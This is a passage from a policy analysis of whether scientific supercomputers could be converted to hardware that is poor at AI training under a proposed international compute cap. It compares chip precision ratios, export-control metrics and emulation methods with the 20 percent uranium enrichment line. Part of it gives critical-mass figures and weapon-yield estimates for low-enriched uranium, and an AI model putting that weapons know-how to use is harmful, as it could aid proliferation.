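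The number of users suggests a much larger role for AI. In slides on NERSC's 2024 survey, Bhimji reported that more than 1,000 people had used PyTorch, a common AI software library, between May and November of that year, and that the number of users of such software had grown more than thirtyfold since 2017. According to ClearML's *Inside NERSC at Berkeley Lab*, about 32 percent of the centre's projects now have the word "learning" in their description, up from 4 percent in 2018.

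Both findings can be true if many scientists run small AI jobs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85 percent of the 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter's accelerators in March 2025 used a single node with four chips. Perlmutter limits jobs to 48 hours, so a one-node job can use at most 192 chip-hours. Monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues begins at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which takes about 2,800 chip-hours on the faster H100.

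The largest grants of machine time now include AI projects. The Oak Ridge computing facility's awards for 2026 include 1.3 million node-hours for AI models of drugs that target RNA, 640,000 for designing proteins from written instructions, and 210,000 for generating huge numbers of simulated weather extremes with machine learning (OLCF, 2026). Some projects are hard to classify, such as one from 2025 that puts a neural network inside a simulation of airflow.

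### What public laboratories are buying

Public laboratories are buying more of the hardware that conversion would remove. In 2019 nearly 70 percent of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers ran on conventional processors alone, according to Nvidia's *The Great Flip*. The share has since fallen below 15 percent.

Nvidia (2026) announced in June that several of the next large machines will use Vera Rubin, its newest platform. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich expects its Blue Lion machine in 2027, with about 30 times the computing power of its current system. Scientists will use it for simulation, machine learning and surrogate models. NERSC's next machine, Doudna, will run AI models and simulate molecules and fusion plasmas. NERSC (2025) included AI training in Doudna's purpose, along with simulation and the analysis of experiments, and NERSC's plan for the machine after that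 includes "pervasive AI".

Los Alamos National Laboratory has ordered three systems. Mission will be used for national security, and Vision for open research, including work on large AI models. Veritas is for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of research tasks with little supervision.

In November 2025 the US president launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. Dongarra and colleagues say it treats AI platforms for science as critical infrastructure.

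These purchases are weaker evidence than they seem, because laboratories can only buy what companies sell. Dongarra and colleagues describe scientific computing as a "specialized, policy-driven niche" that depends on hardware designed for larger markets. A centre that wants a fast machine for simulations may therefore end up with AI accelerators. Perlmutter's users did most of their work in double or 32-bit precision, on chips that also ran AI workloads very well.

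Dongarra and colleagues do not want science to rely on commercial AI hardware forever. They call for a national programme to deliver the same scientific results with about a hundredth of the energy, partly through smaller machines that many institutions could own. The programme would produce better hardware for science, but it would not make that hardware poor at AI training, as conversion requires. The machines would have to run simulation and AI together, and they expect the new designs to benefit AI as well.

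### How large the science models are

The AI that scientists train uses the same arithmetic as frontier training, but usually far less of it. For the common type of model known as a transformer, engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens processed

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word, an amino acid or a letter of DNA. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The largest version of Evo 2, a model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters, and Nvidia says its dataset contains 8.85 trillion DNA letters. If the model processed each letter once, its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 8.85 trillion, or 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

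The table compares science models with two general-purpose models and applies the limits in the draft agreement. Developers seem to publish few comparable figures for materials models.

| Model | Subject | Training compute, FLOP | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | Proteins | about 1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No approval needed |
| AMPLIFY-120M | Proteins | 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No approval needed |
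| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No approval needed |
| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| ESM3 | Proteins | more than 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| EDEN | DNA | 1.95 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Evo 2 | DNA | about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
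| GPT-4.5 | General | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Banned |

The three smallest figures come from *ProtModernBERT* (2026). The compute figure for the ESMC 6B model comes from AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, and the one for xTrimoPGLM comes from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. EvolutionaryScale and Basecamp Research published the figures for their own models, ESM3 and EDEN respectively. Scher and colleagues estimated the compute for DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch AI estimated it for GPT-4.5.

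It is harder to tell where weather models fall under the limits. Yu and colleagues used more than 430,000 GPU-hours for their experiments. If every chip had trained at the draft's assumed speed for an H100, the total would be about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, spread over many runs of five different models. Real weather training is probably slower, so a single run is likely to be well below the ban's threshold, although it might need approval.

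The table overrepresents large models because their developers are more likely to publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly from universities. A minority have compute estimates, which range from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the largest biology-specific runs used about a hundredth as much compute as frontier runs. About one model in five was a modified version of an existing model, which normally takes much less compute than training from scratch.

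A ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore affect few known science models, but these include some of the most ambitious. EvolutionaryScale found that larger versions of ESM3 could solve harder protein design problems, and used the model to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58 percent of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. A ban would probably have delayed this kind of work, unless the technical body had made an exception.

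But progress does not always require larger training runs. Training ESMC 6B took less than a quarter of the compute used for ESM3, and the predictor built on it slightly outperformed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies. Epoch AI thinks biological AI is limited more by the amount and quality of data than by computing power.

Demand for compute could still outgrow the limits. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest protein language models had grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes this as a slowdown from the years before. At that rate, training compute would grow from the level of ESMC 6B to more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in just over a year.

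Governments would also find it hard to raise the limit just enough for science. EDEN and Evo 2 each used about half as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a general model close to the frontier in 2025. A limit of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would allow larger versions of both, but also another model like DeepSeek-R1. An exception for models trained only on biological data would be more precise, but these models can carry their own risks. The 2023 US order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for them, a thousandth of its threshold for general models.

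### Running large models instead of training them

Scientists can also use large models that others have trained. The draft would let them keep using existing AI, so a ban on new training runs would not take these tools away.

This can require little hardware. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* reports running the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on one rented H100. The draft lets an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, so a university department could do the same without inspectors.

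Some researchers do not need their own accelerator. *Beyond the Black Box* used a copy of Evo 2 on Nvidia's servers to predict which variants of a human gene cause disease. On the 39 variants that allowed a direct comparison, Evo 2 scored 0.708 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while AlphaMissense, a more specialised predictor, scored 0.935. The sample was small, but the larger, more general model was not the best choice for this task.

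Large general models can also operate the specialised ones. Since June 2026, Basecamp Research has offered EDEN through Anthropic's Claude. A scientist can ask Claude for an antibiotic against a resistant bacterium, and Claude uses EDEN to propose candidates, so the scientist can use two large models without training either. Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research* reports that 97 percent of the antimicrobial peptides EDEN designed were active in the laboratory.

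A converted centre could therefore still offer its users a good deal of AI by renting time in monitored data centres. Renting would suit occasional questions better than surrogates that exchange data with a simulation at every step. It would also make public science dependent on companies, which Dongarra and colleagues want to avoid. Some laboratories could not use rented machines for confidential data because they could not send it outside.

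Scientists would still lose the better general models that companies would otherwise have trained. This could be the greatest harm a compute cap does to science, but it would be the same whether or not the laboratories converted their machines. It is a reason to doubt the cap or make it temporary, and it matters little in deciding which chips a computing centre should own.

### How many accelerators science would need to keep

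A centre could convert the part of its machine that runs simulations and keep a smaller number of accelerators for AI. The training figures give a rough idea of how many a country would need. A run the size of ESMC 6B takes about 66,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed in the draft, so about 760 H100s running all year could complete 100 of them. Many scientists would train in slower 16-bit arithmetic, which could double the number of chips needed, and trial runs would require more still.

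Even 3,000 H100s would be fewer than half the number of accelerators in Perlmutter, although each H100 is considerably faster. Chip supply would matter more to most scientists than the limit on training runs. If governments stopped accelerator production altogether, laboratories would have to share a shrinking stock with everyone who wanted to run existing models. Reserving a modest number of accelerators for science would solve much of this problem.

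But the reserve would need guards and inspectors, because 3,000 H100s working together could pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take them about 13 months, which would give other governments much longer to notice and respond.

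## Whether chips have a dividing line like 20 percent enrichment

A conversion programme needs a rule for which hardware laboratories may own freely and which must be guarded or replaced. For reactors, the rule is that fuel must contain less than 20 percent uranium-235, which an inspector can check from a small sample. A compute cap could use a similar rule if some measurable property separated simulation chips from AI chips. Otherwise officials would have to judge each machine separately.

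### Where the 20 percent line comes from

A bomb works only if enough of the neutrons from each fission cause further fissions. Uranium-238 contributes little to this chain reaction, so uranium at lower enrichment wastes more neutrons. A builder can compensate with more material, because a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface. The critical mass therefore rises steeply as enrichment falls.

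| Enrichment | Approximate critical mass of a bare sphere, kg | Uranium-238 per kg of uranium-235, kg |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 50 | 0.08 |
| 19.75% | 780 | 4.1 |
| 15% | 1,350 | 5.7 |
| 12% | more than 2,000 | 7.3 |
| 4% | no mass is enough | 24 |

The 12 percent figure is an extrapolation from the rows above it. A neutron-reflecting layer around the sphere lowers all these masses, so the table shows how quickly the required mass grows, not how much a weapon would need.

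The 20 percent line is not a physical threshold. In *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) put the physical limit at about 6 percent enrichment, below which uranium of normal density cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction in any quantity. They trace the 20 percent line to 1954, when the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied the fuel that the United States planned to export. The US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent was unusable in weapons, but that uranium between 10 and 20 percent was usable in sufficient quantity. It still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more, but it limited those exports to small quantities.

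Later rules dropped the condition about quantity. The commission exempted uranium below 20 percent from its domestic security rules, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium. The full reasons remain classified. The line has a basis in physics, since the critical mass rises steeply as enrichment falls, but it is a convention because officials chose where on that curve to set it.

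Much lower enrichment would also have created a different danger, because the fuel would have produced more plutonium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 within days, and for the same amount of uranium-235, fuel enriched to 4 percent contains about six times as much uranium-238 as fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. Plutonium is an excellent bomb material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of it as roughly enough for a weapon, compared with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. Using the plutonium in a weapon would require separating it chemically from highly radioactive spent fuel.

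### The argument for a line at 12 percent

Kemp and colleagues argue that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon. Using public data and a formula from the wartime bomb project, they estimate that several hundred to 1,000 kilograms of 19.75 percent uranium could match or exceed the 15-kiloton yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The finished weapon would be heavy but might still be transportable.

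A critic could answer that such a weapon would probably fail, because uranium-238 emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and reduce the yield. Kemp and colleagues reply that this problem is about 300 times as bad in reactor-grade plutonium as in 15 percent uranium, when both are scaled to their critical masses, and that bombs made from reactor-grade plutonium have worked. Their estimate is less certain than a weapons laboratory's would be, because the exact constants in the formula are secret. They acknowledge this and ask Congress to commission a classified study with an independent review.

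Defenders of the old line can also point out that research reactors hold little fuel. Nigeria's converted core contains 10.4 kilograms of uranium. Kemp and colleagues accept that small quantities once made the exemption reasonable. They worry mainly about a new generation of power reactors that would each hold several hundred to many thousands of kilograms.

The largest research reactors, however, would come closer than Nigeria's to having enough LEU for a weapon. ATR in Idaho used about 120 kilograms of HEU a year. By the National Academies' formula, replacing that would take roughly 680 to 1,130 kilograms of LEU, so a year's supply could fall within the range that Kemp and colleagues consider enough for a weapon. Conversion would still make theft much harder, since a thief would have to take most of the year's supply.

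One proposal is to limit power reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent enrichment, or else guard large quantities of anything above that as strictly as highly enriched uranium. A 12 percent limit would have been very hard for research reactors to meet. A core that needs 9 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre at 19.75 percent would need at least 14.8 grams at 12 percent, close to the 15.9 grams in solid uranium-molybdenum foil. The 20 percent line was useful partly because engineers could meet it, and a line for chips would have to be achievable too.

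### The ratio of low precision to double precision

The nearest equivalent to enrichment is probably the ratio of a chip's low-precision speed to its double-precision speed. Most AI training uses low precision and many simulations need double precision, so a low ratio should indicate a scientific chip. Dongarra and colleagues list the peak speeds of three generations of Nvidia accelerators in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second.

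| Accelerator | 16-bit speed | Double-precision speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 | 67 | 15 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 40 | 56 |
| Vera Rubin | 4,000 | 33 | 121 |

The ratio of 16-bit to double-precision speed has risen eightfold, because Nvidia quadrupled the first and halved the second. A rule would have to define these speeds carefully. The H200 reaches 67 TFLOPS in double precision only on its matrix units. Its general-purpose units reach 33.5, and using that figure would double its ratio to 30.

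The corresponding ratio for complete machines also varies widely. On the two TOP500 benchmarks, it was 3.6 for LineShine and 24.4 for SoftBank's B200 machine. A limit between those figures would separate a machine built for simulation from one built for AI.

A chip can be very good at both, however. AMD expects its MI430X accelerator, due in 2027, to reach 288 TFLOPS in double precision and 9,200 in 4-bit arithmetic. AMD lists no 16-bit figure on its product page, but if speed halves each time the numbers double in length, as it often does, the chip would reach about 2,300 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. Its ratio of 16-bit to double-precision speed would then be 8, lower than the H200's, even though it would be about as fast as a B200 at AI training.

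The chip is due to go into Oak Ridge's Discovery supercomputer and two European machines, Alice Recoque and Herder. The performance figures are still engineering projections.

A chip designer can lower the ratio of low-precision to double-precision speed by adding double-precision units, without removing any low-precision ones. A limit on the ratio would therefore work only alongside a limit on low-precision speed itself. Enrichment does not have this weakness, because each additional percentage point of uranium-235 leaves one percentage point less of uranium-238.

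### Double precision from low-precision units

The ratio could also mislead because software can produce double-precision results on low-precision units. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each matrix of 64-bit numbers into several matrices of shorter numbers, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results. It works much like multiplying 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator that can multiply only two-digit numbers. The user works out 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, puts the right number of zeros after each product, and adds up the results.

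With eight pieces per matrix, the method needs up to 64 multiplications, although the software can skip those too small to affect the answer. A newer version scales the numbers to integers, divides them by 15 or 16 different divisors and keeps only the remainders. It then does one matrix multiplication per divisor and reconstructs the answer from the resulting remainders. A B200 can do 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, so even with 16 multiplications its theoretical speed is 4,500 / 16, or 281 TFLOPS, which is seven times its native double-precision speed.

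The method is already in ordinary use. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that Nvidia includes it in its standard library for matrix calculations. According to *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025), an optimised version did more work per watt than native double-precision hardware. The method also does not depend on one number format. Nvidia has sharply cut 8-bit integer speed on its newest chips, but *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows that 4-bit units can reproduce the same integer calculations exactly.

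How much scientific work emulation can take over is in dispute. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, estimate less than 10 percent. They work for AMD, which sells chips with strong double precision, so they have an interest in the answer, but their measurements show real limits. On a B200, 8-bit integer emulation was faster than native arithmetic only for matrices with at least about 4,096 rows and columns. For matrices ten times as wide, emulation raised memory use from 37.5 to about 120 gigabytes.

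They also found a case in which the emulation lost accuracy. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts, which should leave the product unchanged. Native double precision gave the same answer each time. The emulated answers became less accurate as the powers grew, and were badly wrong once the powers reached about 2<sup>34</sup>.

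Satoshi Matsuoka, director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, takes the opposite view in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). He argues that 8-bit units can do most of the double-precision work in programs dominated by matrix calculations, including many that depend mainly on memory speed. He calculates that this emulation could raise the double-precision speed of Nvidia's B300 from about 1.3 to about 135 TFLOPS. His figures are mostly projections from a model of the hardware, and he plans to publish the remaining measurements later. He concedes that the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many simulations use to break a pattern into waves, would run 4.9 to 6.7 times slower than the chip's memory allows.

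Both sides accept that emulation works for large, dense matrix multiplications, but they disagree about how much other scientific work it can handle. Even partial success would weaken a rule based on the ratio. Nvidia advertises about 200 TFLOPS of emulated double precision for matrix multiplication on Rubin, which would lower its ratio from 121 to 20 if a regulator accepted that figure. To prevent this, the rule would have to count only native double precision. Scientists whose programs suited emulation would then have good reason to object, since an AI chip would serve them well. Emulation would also give manufacturers less reason to build separate chips for science.

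### Memory bandwidth and interconnect

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its own memory, matters to AI, and it rose from 4.8 terabytes a second on the H200 to 22 on Vera Rubin. Simulations need bandwidth at least as much as AI does. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 47 workloads on a current AMD accelerator and found that memory bandwidth was the main constraint on most.

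AMD's next generation of chips includes the MI430X, for science and AI, and the MI455X, mainly for AI. Both offer 23.3 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, but the MI430X runs at 288 TFLOPS in double precision and the MI455X at 5. A bandwidth limit could not separate them, and a strict one would hurt the scientists whom conversion is meant to protect.

The same measurements show that a scientific chip does need double-precision arithmetic fast enough to use its memory bandwidth. In Matsuoka's example, a simple grid calculation does half an operation for each byte it reads. A B300 has enough bandwidth to run it at 4 TFLOPS, but its native double-precision arithmetic reaches only 1.3 TFLOPS. Świrydowicz and colleagues divided their workloads into 131 pieces of code and calculated that arithmetic speed would limit about 50 of them on Vera Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

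The interconnect may be a better dividing line, because frontier training needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Each of AMD's MI430X chips can send 384 gigabytes a second to the other three in its group of four, with no switch between them. Peddie (2026), in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*, says this layout suits the exchanges between neighbouring cells that are common in simulations. Nvidia's NVL72 servers link 72 accelerators in one group, which suits AI better.

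But the interconnect is a property of the whole machine, and an owner could improve parts of it by changing cables and switches. Limits on it also have a poor record. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out that Nvidia's A800, a version of an earlier chip that met the 2022 US export rules, could still do complex AI work. They also say it is unclear how efficiently developers can train a model across many separate clusters, or on many weaker chips instead of fewer powerful ones. Until researchers know that, nobody can say how slow the links would have to be.

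### The formula in the export rules

US export controls already draw a line for chips, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers multiplied

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is a chip's peak TFLOPS times the bit length. An H100 reaches 989 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Because the formula includes the bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit has the same TPP whichever speed the manufacturer quotes. The 2023 rules set their main threshold at a TPP of 4,800.

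A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if applicants met certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 falls below both limits, and the B200 exceeds both.

TPP measures raw computing power and was not designed to identify scientific chips. It puts them at a serious disadvantage because they are built for double precision, which uses the longest numbers and so adds the most to the score per operation.

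| Accelerator | TPP from double precision | TPP from low precision |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 4,288 | 15,824 |
| B200 | 2,560 | 36,000 |
| Vera Rubin | 2,112 | 140,000 |
| MI430X | 18,432 | 36,800 |

The low-precision column uses 16-bit speeds for the first two chips, an 8-bit speed for Vera Rubin and a 4-bit speed for the MI430X. If AMD made an MI430X with no low-precision units, the chip would be an excellent candidate for a converted supercomputer, but its TPP would still be 18,432, higher than an H100's. It could train a model only by running low-precision numbers through its double-precision units at 288 TFLOPS, about 29 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed.

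The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the same problem. It defines an H100-equivalent both as 989 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and as a TPP of 15,824. The hypothetical chip would count as 0.29 of an H100 by the first definition and 1.16 by the second. One solution would be to treat every number longer than 16 bits as a 16-bit number. The chip's TPP would then be 4,608, just below the 2023 threshold.

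### Ordinary processors that cross the line

A simpler rule would exempt conventional processors (CPUs) and restrict only graphics chips and other accelerators. That distinction is weakening because CPU designers now add units for matrix arithmetic. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products, including CPUs. Tesla's D1 chip and three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors appeared to need a full licence for export to China, and 13 of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to qualify for a faster procedure. US officials had probably not meant to control CPUs at all.

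Manufacturers rarely publish the speeds needed to calculate TPP for CPUs, so CSET worked them out by multiplying the number of cores by each core's operations per cycle and the cycles per second. For example, a processor with 64 cores, each doing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle at 2.9 billion cycles a second, reaches about 380 trillion operations a second. Its TPP is 380 × 8, or about 3,040, roughly a fifth of an H100's. This is a theoretical maximum. CSET notes that customers mainly use CPUs to run finished AI models.

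Scher and colleagues conclude that there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft instead sets a limit on the total computing power of a cluster. That makes sense for deciding which sites to inspect, but a laboratory could not become exempt by choosing different hardware, because Scher and colleagues expect every supercomputer to exceed the limit.

A manufacturer could still make a CPU or accelerator less useful for AI by disabling its matrix units. Intel similarly disabled a vector unit on its Alder Lake processors, first through internal software and later by permanently disconnecting the circuit. An inspector could trust a disconnected circuit much more than a software setting, and a limit on low-precision speed would give manufacturers a reason to make chips with disconnected matrix units.

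### A line that moves

Estimates of the enrichment at which uranium becomes usable in weapons have changed little in 70 years. The Atomic Energy Commission concluded that it was about 10 percent, and Kemp and colleagues now say about 12 percent. How capable a model can be trained under a given computing limit changes much faster, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

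Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 243 over five years. The estimate is uncertain, and small differences in the annual rate compound quickly.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Fall over five years | Computing needed today to match a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP run in five years |
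|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32 times | 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Threefold | 243 times | 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Fourfold | 1,024 times | 1.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

At the threefold rate, a training run at the draft's legal limit could in five years match a model trained today with nearly four times the computing used for GPT-4.5. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a size for which the draft now requires no approval. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to a fifteenth of one.

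Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. They also warn that AI that automates research could speed up further improvements. Their draft therefore restricts research on training methods as well as hardware. They expect that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

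Better training methods would also limit how long substitute hardware could hold back AI training. The hypothetical MI430X without low-precision units would train about 14 times slower than Vera Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic (4,000 / 288). If training methods improved threefold a year, a cluster of these chips could match the same number of Rubin chips today in about two and a half years. A disadvantage of 100 times would last about four years. Conversion could still give governments useful time, but they would have to lower the limit regularly or slow research on training methods.

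### The objection that AI has no threshold

In June 2025, AI Frontiers published the strongest general criticism of the nuclear comparison. The article argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even one old bomb changes a country's position. AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, so no particular amount of computing makes a country an AI power.

Uranium also becomes dangerous gradually, and governments still agreed on a line, but that answers only part of the criticism. A bomb builder without enough HEU has no bomb, whereas a developer just below a computing limit has a model almost as good as one just above it. A line for chips would therefore slow developers more than exclude them. It could still be worthwhile if the greatest dangers come from much larger models.

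AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. Scher and colleagues want to prevent this danger, but they admit that nobody knows how much computing would produce superintelligence, so they set their limit low. The two articles disagree mainly about whether such a threshold exists, and measuring chips cannot settle that question.

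The article also argues that governments cannot deny chips to others the way they can deny enriched uranium. It cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually match the few firms that dominate production. This is a serious problem for a worldwide cap but matters less for conversion, because a national supercomputing centre is a large public institution with a known address. Still, converting every such centre would achieve little if other buyers could easily obtain accelerators.

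### What would settle the matter

Reuel and colleagues list as an open question which properties of a chip best indicate that it suits AI, and how these differ from the properties scientists need. Engineers could answer much of this by running the same set of scientific programs and the same large training job on several kinds of machine, such as H200 and MI430X clusters, a machine like LineShine, and one whose matrix units the manufacturer had permanently disabled.

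They would have to test whole clusters, because testing a single chip shows little about the interconnect. They would also need to measure the work done per unit of electricity and per dollar, since an owner can make up for slow chips by buying more. Uranium enriched to less than 6 percent cannot produce an explosion in any quantity, but no similar floor is known for chips.

If the machines fell into two distinct groups, governments could set a limit in the gap between them, even if the exact position was arbitrary. They could work out how soon they had to review the limit by dividing the width of the gap by the pace of algorithmic progress. If the machines instead formed a continuous range, any limit would either ban some good scientific machines or allow some that could train large models, and officials would have to decide which error they preferred.

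## Whether hardware built for science could still train large models

Researchers have trained AI models on supercomputers that contain no GPUs or other AI accelerators. Each processor in the fastest of these machines trains models several times more slowly than an AI chip, which would delay a frontier training run but not prevent it. A substitute for AI accelerators would have to be much slower still at training while running simulations well. The candidates are machines with only conventional processors, accelerators built around double precision, machines built for a single kind of simulation, and ordinary accelerators with slow links between them.

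### How long a training run takes

Training time = total FLOP ÷ sustained speed

Sustained speed is a machine's average speed over a whole job. It is always lower than the theoretical peak, and engineers call the ratio of the two utilisation. A machine that sustains 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second reaches 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the threshold for the draft agreement's ban, in about 12 days and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little over three years.

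*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would take the same machine about two years. The leading models of 2026 probably used more, but firm figures are scarce.

| Machine | Main chips | Sustained training speed, operations per second | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for a run the size of GPT-5's | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
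|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Nvidia Hopper | 9.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> (assumed) | 30 hours | 12 weeks | 4 months |
| LineShine, China | Conventional processors | 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> (measured) | 8 days | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| New Sunway, China | Conventional processors | 1.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> (measured) | 12 days | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Fugaku, Japan | Conventional processors | 2.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> (assumed) | 55 days | 10 years | 15 years |

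JUPITER's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 23.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). The table assumes a utilisation of 40 percent for JUPITER, close to the average of several large language-model runs on GPUs, and 10 percent for Fugaku. It also assumes that each machine does nothing else during training, which would shut out a national centre's other users.

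### LineShine

LineShine is the best available test of a processor-only machine, because it leads the world in double-precision performance and its owners have used it for AI. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a global climate model with a one-kilometre grid that simulates 1.73 years of atmosphere per day. Other teams have used the machine to simulate turbulence, earthquakes and the airflow around a whole aircraft. Large applications kept 84 percent of their efficiency on average as they spread across the machine.

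Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model on LineShine to compress satellite images (*Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, 2026). They used 40,960 processors and sustained 1.54 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, 15.7 percent of the theoretical peak. They say the percentage was low partly because each group of 38 cores has only 4 gigabytes of fast memory, and a processor reads from another processor's memory a tenth as fast as from its own. They also say that most AI software is designed for GPUs, so the processors spent much of their time on scheduling and other overheads.

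Zhang and colleagues list a language-model run on 6,144 H100s that sustained 1.42 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or about 232 trillion per H100. Each LineShine processor sustained 38 trillion, about a sixth as many, although the two chips use similar amounts of electricity. The two runs trained different language models, so the ratio is approximate.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that better software could recover much of the lost speed. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes their tests of training a model that predicts the forces between atoms. The largest version had 11.5 billion parameters. On LineShine, one training step initially took 40.7 seconds. Changes such as reserving some cores for communication and moving data into fast memory before the processors needed it cut this to 8.1 seconds.

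At full scale, Zhou and colleagues' program reached 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on LineShine and 1.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> on a Chinese machine with about 45,000 GPU-like accelerators. The program used 32-bit arithmetic because calculating forces requires more precision than modeling language. The accelerators are nearly twice as fast as LineShine's processors in 16-bit arithmetic but only about half as fast in 32-bit, so they would probably have done better on a language model. Zhou and colleagues fully trained only a smaller version, with about a billion parameters, and used the larger versions to measure speed.

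LineShine's designers wanted it to be good at AI. They gave every core a matrix unit and supplied a version of PyTorch, and Dongarra describes it as a machine for both simulation and AI. Its training speed therefore shows what conventional processors can do when engineers design the machine with AI in mind. A machine designed to be poor at training could be slower, and the question is how much slower it could be while remaining useful for science.

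### Fugaku and the language models trained without GPUs

Fugaku was the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2020. It has 158,976 processors and a peak of 2.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, four times its double-precision peak. In June 2026 it still ranked third on HPCG, a benchmark that, like many simulations, depends mainly on memory speed. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists it at 16.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, compared with 22.0 for LineShine and 17.4 for El Capitan.

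A Japanese team trained the language model Fugaku-LLM on the Fugaku supercomputer, partly because GPUs were scarce. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) reports that the model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 380 billion tokens using 13,824 of Fugaku's processors. The team made matrix multiplication six times faster and communication three times faster. The model scored best on a Japanese test among open models trained on original Japanese data.

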